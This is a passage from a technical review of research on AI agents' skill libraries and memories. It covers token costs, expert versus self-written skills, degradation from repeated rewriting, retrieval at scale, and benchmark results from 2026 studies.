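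Even without the cost of building its library, AgentOptimizer typically cost 17% to 40% more per problem than ReAct, because the model had to read about the available functions. Since it was no more accurate, running it on more test problems would only have increased the extra cost.

*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens agents use to write skills for office, coding and data tasks. In one condition, an agent attempts a task, writes skills based on that attempt, and then repeats the task in a fresh workspace. MiniMax-M2.7's score rose from 91.0% to 94.5%, but the full process used nearly four times as many tokens as simply doing the task. That total covers only one reuse of the skills, and further reuse would lower the average number of tokens spent on writing them per use. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, so the small gain may be noise.

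Libraries can still save money in other settings. For example, SpeedRunner's cost per episode fell as it learned, even including the cost of maintaining its library.

### Web tasks and newer models

Competition mathematics may be a poor place to look for reuse, since each problem tends to need its own trick. In the Game of 24, by contrast, one solver works for every puzzle. Website tasks fall in between, because two tasks in the same online shop have different goals but use the same menus and search box.

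Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested three systems on 655 such tasks from the WebArena benchmark, using more recent models. AWM writes down workflows, ASI writes functions, and ReasoningBank records reasoning strategies from successes and failures. All three agents could take ten steps per task. The baseline had no memory of earlier tasks but could take fifteen steps, and a simple program removed duplicate text from the pages it read. These are the averages over three runs with Gemini 3 Flash:

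| System | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with fifteen steps | 44.8% | 73,600 |
| ASI | 41.0% | 107,300 |
| AWM | 39.3% | 99,300 |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% | 82,600 |

The baseline also came first with GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen 3.6-27B, though with GPT-5.4-mini it used slightly more tokens than AWM and ReasoningBank. The baseline tied with ReasoningBank on a set of office-software tasks.

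The extra steps don't fully explain the result. With Gemini 3 Flash, a plain agent limited to ten steps and reading the unedited pages solved about 41.4% of tasks, averaged over the same four websites, using about 73,000 tokens. That is as good as any of the three library systems, so here the modules used more tokens without raising the average score. One problem with ASI is that its functions refer to buttons and fields by identifiers that can change when a page updates, so a function may click on the wrong thing halfway through.

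These results partly answer the objection that the earlier experiments used weak models. The three systems weren't worthwhile even with newer models, perhaps because such models can already navigate websites. But the agents built their stores during the test, and Hajimiri and colleagues note that the resources used to build a library beforehand should be counted differently because they can be spread over many uses.

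It can also be reasonable to compare agents without matching their budgets. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of evaluation methods, Zhang (2026) separates the question of whether adding a library improves results, with its extra computation included, from the question of whether the library is the best use of a fixed budget. An operator who can pay for the extra tokens may care only about the first question, but answering it doesn't show that the agent learned anything from earlier tasks.

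### Gains that remain after a fair comparison

If an agent does better while using fewer tokens, extra computation can't explain the gain. Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026) found this in *SkillCraft*, using 126 tasks that repeat the same steps for several items, such as analysing five code repositories. Agents could save a sequence of tool calls as a function and run it again. With this option, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 87% to 90%, and its average token use fell from 1.23 million to 0.26 million on the tasks it solved both with and without the option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also solved slightly more tasks, with 71% fewer tokens.

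Much of this saving probably comes from running the same function several times within one task. GPT-5.2 ran each saved function 3.8 times on average, and each task contained three to five items. Under the strict definition above, running a function on five repositories for one task doesn't count as reuse. A separate experiment with Gemini 3 Pro comes closer to showing reuse across tasks. With skills from easier versions of the tasks, the model solved 19 of the 21 hard versions, up from 16, and used 41% fewer tokens on them.

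*Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain from reusing software components, although extra computation may explain part of it. Its system, LEGO (no relation to LEGO-Prover), rebuilds Python packages whose source code the researchers have removed. It retrieves components from a library, has a model adapt them to the new package, then tests and revises the result. On a scale where 0 is an empty package and 1 matches the original, GPT-5.6-terra scored 0.513 with LEGO and 0.318 without it. Scores were also higher when the model adapted components than when it could only read the retrieved code or had to use it unchanged. LEGO kept its advantage when the researchers rebuilt the library from a separate set of repositories.

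Most of that library is existing software. Of its 1,424 components, 871 came from code repositories and 210 from the web, while the system took the other 343 from its own successful runs. The result is good evidence that reuse can help, but much weaker evidence that agents can write components worth reusing. It also fits Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' suggestion that language models may struggle to produce general tools and would do better with libraries made by people.

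The best evidence for self-written libraries comes from robotics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, had agents write programs to control simulated robots, with an hour per task, or two for the hardest set. They compared three arrangements with the same total time: one session with a library inherited from earlier tasks, one session without a library, and the best of three shorter sessions without one. The advantage of the library agent over the three short sessions then splits into two parts:

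library − best of three = (one session − best of three) + (library − one session)

Only the second part measures what the agent gained from earlier tasks, but the first can be very large. On tasks with hidden hardware faults, Claude Opus 5 scored 66 points higher with one long session than with three short ones, because it typically needed 28 minutes to get its first success and each short session lasted only 20. Someone who compared the library only with short sessions would have credited all 66 points to the library.

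Averaged over five models and five sets of tasks, the second part depended on how well the model did without a library:

| Success without a library | Average gain from the library |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 3.0 points |
| 30% to 80% | 12.0 points |
| Above 80% | 0.9 points |

Strong models had little room to improve on easy tasks, and struggling models rarely reused what they had saved. Between these extremes, some gains were large, such as Kimi K3's rise from 30.1% to 51.9% on the hardest set. In one of those tasks, the program it wrote without the library closed the robot's fingers on top of a banana and failed all ten tests. The program it wrote with the library called a grasping function from an earlier banana task and passed all ten.

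The researchers matched these comparisons by time, so the agents may still have used different numbers of tokens. The source of the library also mattered. On the same hardest set, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 46.9% of tasks with no library, 42.4% with its own library, and 60.6% with one that another model had written.

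## Can models write skills worth keeping?

GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the robot tasks with another model's library than with its own, so who writes a library can matter a great deal. The same is true of written skills. An expert can put years of practice into a skill file, while a model that writes one before trying the task can draw only on its training.

### Expert skills and self-written skills

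*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) compared skills curated by people with skills written by models on 84 tasks from 11 domains, each with automatic pass-or-fail tests. Seven combinations of model and harness produced 7,308 trajectories under three conditions: the agent had no skills, had a folder of curated skills, or was told to write down relevant procedures before starting. In the third condition, the model had not yet attempted the task or seen any results, so the procedures came from its own knowledge.

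Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. Self-written procedures lowered it by an average of 1.3 points across the five combinations that supported them. Only Claude Opus 4.6 improved, by 1.4 points. The models often wrote procedures too vague to help, such as advice to use pandas (a Python library for handling tables) without naming any of its functions.

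Curated skills raised pass rates by 51.9 points in healthcare and 41.9 in manufacturing, but by only 6.0 in mathematics and 4.5 in software engineering. They lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review* points out that the healthcare figure comes from only two tasks. The review also found that the skills fitted their tasks unusually well. For example, one script for comparing hedge funds' holdings covered exactly the two quarters in the task. An agent using a skill written for a related task would probably gain less, so 16.2 points may be an upper bound. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) similarly notes that nearly all the evidence in the field comes from hand-picked skills and agents without memories of earlier work.

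Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a later version of *SkillsBench*, with newer models, 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, but lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks. Results from the two versions can't be compared directly because the tasks have changed. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current set shares 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have new instructions or skills. Still, there is no sign that newer models have stopped needing curated skills.

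The later version also used a more elaborate procedure for self-written skills. In one session, the model read the task and wrote skill files using Anthropic's `skill-creator`, but was told not to solve the task. In a second session, it attempted the task with only those files. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
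|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

These results are good evidence that self-written skills can't replace curated ones, but weaker evidence that self-written skills do harm. Li and colleagues examined twelve trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in ten of them the agent never opened its skill files. An unopened file can't lower a score, so something else in the set-up probably accounts for part of the drop. In Claude Code, for instance, both sessions shared one trial, and writing the skills sometimes used up the time for the task. The researchers chose trajectories with extreme results, so ten in twelve isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents ignore their own skills.

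When the agents did open the files, they sometimes followed bad advice. In a task about a 3D scan, the self-written skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and applied a thousandfold conversion. The curated skill contained a warning against this. In both attempts, the agent ran the script without question and gave a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task may have been ambiguous.) The clearest success for self-written skills came from a task about a web page whose layout kept shifting. The model inspected the page while writing its skill, and listed the faulty components and the identifiers that the tests would check. The skill worked because it contained these facts from the environment, though it would be of little use on any other page.

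### What thirty rewrites remove

A model might do better at improving an expert's skill than at writing one from nothing. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested this with six models in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (November 2026). Each model received a skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and had to find problems and improve the text. It kept revising its own version for thirty rounds, without seeing a task, a test result or anyone's opinion. Agents built on the same models then used the skills.

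On SkillsBench, the average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. One model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, gained 2.3 points from its first rewrite, but by round thirty all six models were at least 10 points below where they had started. After thirty rounds, models did no better with the skills than without them on LogicBench, a set of reasoning questions, and slightly worse on MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations from patients' notes.

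To find out what the skills had lost, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten skills from the one-sentence topic alone. They split the expert skills into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and had a language model check each item against the ten self-written skills. Items that appear in all ten are ones the model readily writes by itself, while those that appear in none are outside what the researchers call the model's prior. Averaged over models and benchmarks, 84.2% of the items in all ten survived thirty rewrites, compared with 23.1% of the items in none.

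The split is fairly reliable. When the researchers had GPT-5.6-Luna write thirty more skills per topic, the items missing from its first ten appeared in only 1.1% of the new skills. A second judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, found a similar gap in survival. The models also tended to lack the same things. Of 6,605 items in the SkillsBench skills, 1,866 were outside every model's prior, so having a different model rewrite a skill might well lose the same material.

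The researchers then edited the round-thirty skills, removing sentences that contradicted lost items and putting those items back. The table shows average pass rates in percent.

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Lost items within the prior restored | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
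| Lost items outside the prior restored | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| All lost items restored | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the lost items outside the prior recovered 8.8 points, and restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4. Guo and colleagues conclude that losing the knowledge outside the prior caused much of the decline. However, the first group was also larger. Multiplying the number of items in each group by its loss rate gives about 2,550 restored items outside the prior and 1,430 within it, averaged over the models. This ratio of 1.8 to 1 is close to the ratio of the gains, so on this comparison alone an item outside the prior might be worth no more than any other. Their better evidence is that restoring the other 1,430 items as well added only 1.3 points. Diminishing returns could explain some of this small gain, but the model could also have supplied much of this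 material without help.

### Skills that learn from test results

Other systems write skills after seeing what happened on real tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write and maintain skills for a larger coding agent whose weights stayed frozen. The small model reads past trajectories and can create a skill, revise it, merge it with another or drop it. For a skill u, its reward is

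R = λ R_Q + R_A × (V_u − b)

R_Q is a language model's rating of the skill's quality, and λ sets its weight. V_u is the coding agent's test score on a related task with the skill, and b is its average score on that task without it. R_A, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agent followed the skill. Suppose the agent passes one attempt in four without the skill, so b = 0.25. If it passes with the skill and follows it fully, the second term is +0.75. If it passes but ignores the skill, the term is zero. If it follows the skill fully and fails, the term is −0.25. A skill that sounds good but doesn't help the agent can therefore earn only the quality rating.

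On three coding benchmarks, CODESKILL raised the agent's average pass rate by 11.0 points, from about 29% without skills to about 40%. It also beat the best of the other skill and memory methods by 5.1 points. One of the three benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2, was not used in training. Besides test results, CODESKILL had outside help from GPT-5.4-mini, which wrote the examples for the early training and rated the skills.

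*Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agents* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps only lessons that recur. The system labels each trajectory with its test result, looks for patterns within one software project, and then keeps those that hold across several. It turns repeated failures into "recovery" skills for getting out of a wrong approach. It uses results on held-out tasks to decide whether to accept each new version of the library.

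The ten resulting skills all came from a training set called SWE-Gym. On SWE-bench Verified, they raised the score of GLM-5.2, an open model, from 73.5% to 75.4% in one harness and from 76.1% to 80.6% in another. On DeepSWE, a harder benchmark of 113 tasks, the scores rose from 43.1% to 48.7% and from 44.8% to 52.5%. A set of general software skills that hadn't come from such outcomes lowered both DeepSWE scores, to 34.5% and 38.6%.

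The ten skills contain surprisingly ordinary advice. One tells the agent to make the smallest edit the evidence supports, test the affected behaviour, and look for the fault elsewhere if a test contradicts the fix. GLM-5.2 could probably write this and plenty of other sensible advice itself, but the test results helped to identify which advice made a difference.

### Skills from existing code

An agent doesn't have to gather all this experience itself, because public software already contains many solutions that people have tested and corrected. In *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted skills from 19,769 popular GitHub repositories to build CodeSkillBank, a collection of just over a million entries.

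One entry comes from software that looks up internet addresses over reusable connections. If a request fails on an old connection, the program should close it, open a new one and retry once. It should not retry a request that fails on a new connection, and it should clear its stored access token only after one particular error. People usually add rules this specific because someone ran into the problem.

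To check an entry, one model rebuilds the code from the description alone and another compares the result with the original. If the description omits an important step, the two versions should differ. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of accepted descriptions to be accurate and 80% of the entries worth keeping. The check doesn't run any tests, so it can confirm that an entry matches the original code but not that the code is correct.

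Tong and colleagues tested CodeSkillBank with nine model settings on eight benchmarks covering software, mathematics, science and computer use. Models with access to it scored higher in 57 of the 72 comparisons, and the average score rose from 42.9 to 47.9. CodeSkillBank also outscored three collections of skills drawn from agents' trajectories, averaging 49.5 on seven benchmarks compared with 32.8 for the best of the three. Such collections can cover only what their agents have done, so this result doesn't show that experience is a poor source of skills in general.

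Skills derived from tested AI-written code worked about as well as skills derived from human-written code, with pass rates of 93.5% and 93.0%. Testing the code may therefore matter more than whether a human or an AI wrote it.

### Where a skill's value comes from

These results suggest that a stored skill helps when it holds information that the weights lack, and that this information has to come from people, from tests or from some other contact with the world. The idea can be put more precisely. Let W stand for the facts that matter to a task, θ for the model's weights and K_t for a skill after t rewrites. If each rewrite depends only on the previous version, the weights and chance, a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

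I(W; K_t | θ) ≤ I(W; K_{t−1} | θ) ≤ … ≤ I(W; K_0 | θ)

Here, I is the information the skill provides about W beyond what the weights already contain. Rewriting the skill can preserve or reduce I, but never increase it. If a model writes a skill from its weights alone, I is zero.

The pattern across subjects in the later *SkillsBench* fits this explanation. Without skills, agents passed 42.0% of the natural science tasks and 45.7% of the mathematics and operations research tasks. Curated skills added 28.8 points in science but only 9.7 in mathematics, although mathematics had almost as much room for improvement. Many of the science tasks depend on a convention or a specialised method. One task, for example, was to use river records to find places at risk of flooding. Agents without skills tried simple thresholds and passed 1.9% of the time. With a curated skill that named the statistical distribution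 the US Geological Survey uses and the functions for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

A skill adds little when the model already knows enough, and it can also hurt performance. Li and colleagues found that some skills replaced a good approach the model already had with a heavier one, or with software the agent couldn't debug.

But a skill can be useful without containing anything new to the model. GPT-4o wrote its own Game of 24 solver, yet it solved far more puzzles once the program was in its memory. SpeedRunner's functions saved money on work the model could already do. The inequality limits how much information a skill can hold, but it doesn't account for the effort of recalling a method or working it out again.

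SkillDiff, a method from Guo and colleagues, is another exception. It leaves the expert's text alone, puts a bold tag on every item outside the model's prior, and adds a request that the agent carry those items into its plan. This raised the SkillsBench pass rate by 4.8 points on average, and all six models improved. The gains ranged from one to eleven of the 87 tasks, so the smaller ones could be noise. The edits added no knowledge about the tasks, and the improvement came from making better use of what the skill already contained.

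"Information the weights lack" is also too strict for CodeSkillBank. Much of that public code was probably in the models' training data, so some trace of it may be in the weights. In practice, it matters whether the model would come up with the right information when it needs it. Asking the model for ten skills on the topic is a reasonable test, although it might still think of something during a task that it would never include in a general guide.

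The explanation also helps predict which skills will last. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* distinguishes skills that add an ability from skills that record how a particular team works. A better model may no longer need instructions for producing a good document, but it won't learn from public text which criteria one company's lawyers apply to a confidentiality agreement, so somebody has to provide them.

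### Improving without an outside signal

Without an outside signal, an agent must judge for itself whether a new version of a skill is better, and its judgement can be badly wrong. BuidlGuidl's *Evaluating agent skills* (2026) describes 92 comparisons of skills for a software toolkit, in which letting the agent grade its own work inflated scores by 60 points.

The agent also can't count on later rewrites to repair the damage from earlier ones. On SkillsBench, only 6% of the items outside the prior that disappeared in the first rewrite were back after thirty rounds, compared with 30% of the other lost items. The text drifted towards what the model would have written by itself, then settled partway there. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner teaches the next, predicts a similar drift towards the learner's existing biases.

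This matters in practice because, according to Guo and colleagues, at least one product, Hermes Agent, edits its skills by default without testing the changes. Their results suggest that such an agent should add to an expert's text instead of rewriting it. A validation gate like SkillOpt's gives more protection, but only for knowledge that its test tasks need, so an edit could delete a rule for a rare case without affecting the score.

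Few working agents are this isolated. They see error messages, file contents and corrections from users, all of which can add new information to a skill. Gao and colleagues report further gains from updating their skills with new trajectories but no test results, using an evaluator whose standards came from earlier tests. However, observations may be of limited use when nothing tells the agent whether it succeeded. In SkillLearnBench, which Guo and colleagues cite, models revised their own skills after watching agents use them, and accuracy rose at first but fell within four rounds. An agent working alone has more scope to improve its skills in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or interpreter can reject a faulty skill even when nobody has supplied the right answer.

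## Does a library keep its value as it grows and as models change?

A proof checker or an interpreter can confirm that a skill works, but a working skill can still leave an agent worse off, because the agent has to check whether the skill applies to every task, even when it doesn't help. Researchers found this problem in the 1980s with PRODIGY, a planning program that learned from its own searches. After solving a problem, PRODIGY wrote control rules about which branches of a search to follow or skip. These rules shortened later searches, but PRODIGY had to check them at every step, so it could become slower as it learned more of them.

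This became known as the utility problem. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, gives the condition for a useful rule: the total benefit of applying it must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. The average gain per task from one stored item is therefore

U = p × S − c

Here p is the share of tasks in which the item applies, S is the average saving when it does, and c is the overhead of checking for it on every task.

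### The price of an unused skill

A skill that saves 2,000 tokens when it applies, but applies in only 1% of tasks, saves an average of 20 tokens per task. Its description, at the typical size for the Agent Skills format, adds 100 tokens to every prompt. With one prompt per task, the agent therefore uses 80 more tokens per task than it would without the skill. The skill would break even if it applied in 5% of tasks.

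The threshold also depends on the kinds of tokens involved. At the prices in the SpeedRunner experiments, a cached input token costs a sixtieth as much as an output token. If the description is read from the cache and the skill saves output tokens, the break-even threshold is below 0.1% of tasks. An agent that calls the model thirty times per task rereads the description each time, which raises the threshold to 2.5%.

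An operator has to count gains in success rate separately. *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* (Francis and Ram, 1994) defines utility relative to a chosen measure, such as running time or solution quality. In its model, the planner would eventually find a solution without any rules, so a rule can help only by making it faster. A language model, however, may fail altogether without a skill. If the skill above also turns one failure per hundred tasks into a success, each extra success takes 8,000 tokens, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the task.

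A library's value also depends on how often the agent searches it. Francis and Ram compare control rules with case-based reasoning, in which a program fetches one similar past solution and adapts it. If a search would examine 81 states unaided but only ten with stored knowledge, that knowledge saves 71 steps. A planner that checks its rules at all ten states does more work than the unaided search if each check takes more than 7.1 steps, while a program that fetches a single case at the start can use up to 71 steps to find it.

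If an agent puts its whole memory into every prompt, it has more to read with each lesson it adds. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) compares this arrangement with retrieving a limited number of lessons. Suppose an agent adds a 100-token lesson after every task and includes all its lessons in each prompt. After 500 tasks, its prompt contains 50,000 tokens of lessons, and it has read about 12.5 million tokens of lessons in total. An agent that retrieves ten lessons per task reads half a million.

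GraphMemory links related lessons. A model picks a few starting points from a short index, and the software loads nearby lessons up to a fixed limit. On FORMULA, a financial reasoning benchmark, GraphMemory with Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 20 million tokens to build its memory and scored 81%. ACE, the playbook system, used 131 million and scored 85%. On FINER, another financial benchmark, Claude scored 75% with GraphMemory, the same as with no memory, and 78% with ACE. GraphMemory also took nearly twice as long as ACE to answer the test questions, so the better choice depends on whether the operator cares most about tokens, time or correct answers.

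### Finding a skill among 34,000

Retrieval only helps if the agent finds the right skill and decides to use it. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, using 34,198 skills from public repositories and 84 tasks from SkillsBench. They started with the benchmark's curated skills and gradually made conditions more realistic. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

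| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent must load the curated skills | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Agent decides whether to load them | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Letting Claude choose which skills to load lowered its score by four points. It loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of runs. When the researchers added irrelevant skills to bring the set to five, that share fell to 31% and the pass rate dropped to 43.5%. Kimi loaded at least one skill in 86% of runs when it had the choice, and forcing it to load them all did not improve its results, so loading a skill doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it well.

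Searching was harder still. A single search based on the task description put 47.0% of the curated skills among its top five results. Claude raised this to 65.5% by writing its own queries, reading the results and searching again. Voyager's search did much better, but its library was far smaller and covered a single game. Training a model specifically to find skills may help. *SkillRet* (2026), a benchmark with more than 63,000 training examples, found that trained models got better at picking out the few sentences in a long request that indicate which skill the request needs.

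Without the curated skills, Claude gained only three points from the whole collection, and the other two models did slightly worse than with no skills. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models are worse at ignoring unhelpful skills, but the losses were only one or two points and could be due to chance.

The agent can recover much of the loss by adapting the skills to the task. In the researchers' method, the agent reads the task and the retrieved skills, makes a trial attempt and judges the result without access to the benchmark's tests. It then writes a new set of skills from the parts that seemed useful. On one task, which involved splitting a neural network across several processors, it combined one skill's instructions for dividing the weights with another's method for passing gradients. The resulting program passed all the tests, whereas the agent had failed with the original skills.

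This refinement raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the curated skills were somewhere in the collection, recovering about three quarters of the loss from having to search. When they weren't, the rate fell from 38.4% to 37.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no curated skills, Claude passed 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% after refining them. Liu and colleagues conclude that refinement makes useful material more effective but can't replace missing material. Kimi's pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because it misjudged which skills had helped.

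The trial attempt also uses computation on every task. The main comparison includes no agent that made a trial attempt without skills, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. A method that uses less computation, improving each skill in advance without knowledge of the task, raised Claude's pass rate by only about two points in the settings where it helped.

### Memories that get worse with use

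An agent can also try to keep its library small by consolidating it, or rewriting many experiences as a few general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this often helps at first and then does harm. They gave coding agents a stream of puzzles based on ARC-AGI, which require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The agents could inspect, revise or delete any of their memories. The table shows accuracy in percent.

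| Model | No memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5 kept some benefit, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse than with no memory. The peak is the best of several measurements, so luck probably exaggerates each rise and fall. The scores are all multiples of 2%, which fits a test of 50 puzzles, and GPT-5.5's rise would then be a single puzzle. Each row alone is weak evidence, but all four models fell at least ten points from their peaks.

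Another experiment rules out bad experience as the cause. Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, and let it build a memory from the correct solutions. It still solved every puzzle when it consolidated all the solutions at once, but when it updated the memory after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved exaggerates the fall, since some of the original successes may have been lucky. In a fairer repeat of the experiment, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten.

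Each rewrite summarizes the previous summary plus something new. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, that detail has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 2% chance of surviving 400. Expert skills decayed in a similar way over thirty rewrites without feedback. Here the agent receives fresh evidence at every step and could in principle restore what it has lost, but its earlier mistakes affect how it interprets that evidence.

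Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which the lessons go wrong:

- The model merges lessons from different kinds of problem. Left to choose, it eventually sorted the puzzles into the right families, but only after 71 steps. When it had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, it often combined families before it could tell them apart.
- A lesson loses the conditions under which it applies. In simulated household tasks, instructions for picking up and placing an object misled the agent on tasks where it first had to clean the object.
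- The lessons fit past examples too closely. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, the agent could still solve the same puzzles but failed on simple variations.

A single bad entry can make an agent much worse at its task. In a simulated online shop, one stored workflow made the agent more likely to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying anything. Deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

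The researchers also restricted what GPT-5.4 could do during an update, to find out which part of the process was responsible.

| Method of updating | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records | 76.6% |

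Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging part. Banning edits gains 20.8 points (first and third rows), but hiding earlier lessons while the model writes new ones gains almost as much, 20.0 points (second and fourth rows). An agent that never edits its lessons can therefore still pass on old errors if it reads earlier lessons before writing the next one. Deleting lessons helped, which fits Minton's arithmetic.

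### Maintaining a library

The last row of that table suggests the simplest remedy, which is to keep the original records. On the household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 58% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 79% with ACE, and 90% with raw records of earlier attempts in its context. When agents on the puzzle stream could choose between keeping records and consolidating them, they mostly kept the records, and they did about as well when they couldn't consolidate.

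Raw records don't always give the best results. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, ACE scored 74% and the full set of records 66%. Records also take up far more space than lessons, so the amount of text an agent has to read grows quickly. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some kind of summary, but recommend writing one only when there is a good reason and keeping the evidence behind it. The agent can then return to the original attempts if a lesson turns out to be wrong.

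Another approach is to measure how much each item helps. Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, describe EvoLib, which stores skills and written insights. For each problem, EvoLib typically makes several attempts with different items from the library in the prompt and has the model estimate how good each solution is. It then compares attempts that had item z in the prompt with those that didn't:

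future gain of z = log(mean score with z) − log(mean score without z)

If attempts average 0.6 with an item and 0.4 without it, the gain is log(1.5), or about 0.41. Over time, the average gain is zero for a useless item and negative for a harmful one. EvoLib draws items with a high average gain more often. For each skill, it also adds a term for immediate value, based on whether the attempts that produced the skill scored better than the others. This allows a promising new skill to appear in prompts before it has a record of its own.

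EvoLib also limits consolidation. It compares a new item only with its nearest neighbour and merges the two only if they are close in meaning and do the same job. When it merged two insights about a robot with two grippers, the merged version kept the conditions that both grippers must be free and that several objects in the same room need moving. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the library still had fewer than 2,000 items after 5,000 rounds, compared with more than 4,000 without merging.

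With GPT-4o and equal token budgets, EvoLib passed 40.8% of the hard BigCodeBench problems, compared with 37.2% for choosing the best of many independent attempts and 35.8% for Dynamic Cheatsheet. A version without merging did worse, so consolidation can help when the agent does it sparingly. These results are encouraging, but the experiments don't include a long puzzle stream like the one on which other memories decayed. Fewer than half of the BigCodeBench solutions the model accepted were correct, though Xu and colleagues argue that averaging over many rounds limits the damage from these errors. EvoLib's weights also measure only an item's benefit, not the number of tokens it uses.

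Average scores can hide losses, because an agent may learn new tasks while forgetting how to do old ones. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) track this with a "hold rate", the probability that an agent that has passed a task passes it again on the next trial. They tested customer-service agents on 97 simulated banking tasks, with four trials of each. After each trial, some agents learned only whether they had succeeded. Others also received the correct sequence of actions when they failed.

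Mistral Large solved 6.4% of trials without memory, 10.3% when it learned only the outcome and 17.0% with corrections. But its hold rate, the share of passes followed by another pass on the same task, was 0.88 with outcomes alone and 0.65 with corrections. With corrections, it passed 9, 18, 16 and 23 tasks in the four trials, an overall rise, although roughly 15 of the 43 passes in the first three trials were followed by a failure on the same task.

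A hold rate needs to be compared with the rate for agents without memory, since they also give inconsistent results. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a success 70% of the time without memory and 83% of the time with corrections. An operator who tracks the hold rate and keeps old versions of the store could undo a harmful update. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

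### When another model reads the library

Tablan and colleagues also had each model read the other's finished store. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of trials with Claude's store, up from 6.4% without memory, and Claude solved 31.4% with Mistral's store, up from 24.8%. Mistral seems to have done better with Claude's store than with its own, since it passed 23.7% of tasks in its final trial with its own. Claude did better with its own store, passing 49.5% in its final trial.

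These stores transferred well between models partly because much of their knowledge came from the bank's procedures and had little to do with either model. Both models had written their rules from verified corrections to the same banking tasks. Lessons that a model draws from its own habits may transfer less well. Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier system, MemCollab, whose developers found that an agent could perform worse with another model's memory than with none. Most of the other evidence is favourable, including GPT-4.1 Mini's gains from the prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B.

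A new model may also take over maintaining an old library. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 build a memory for the household tasks, then had the much weaker GPT-5-nano keep updating it. Three models did worse with the memory as the updates went on. Memories also declined when stronger models maintained them, so the change of model may not be the main reason for the decline.

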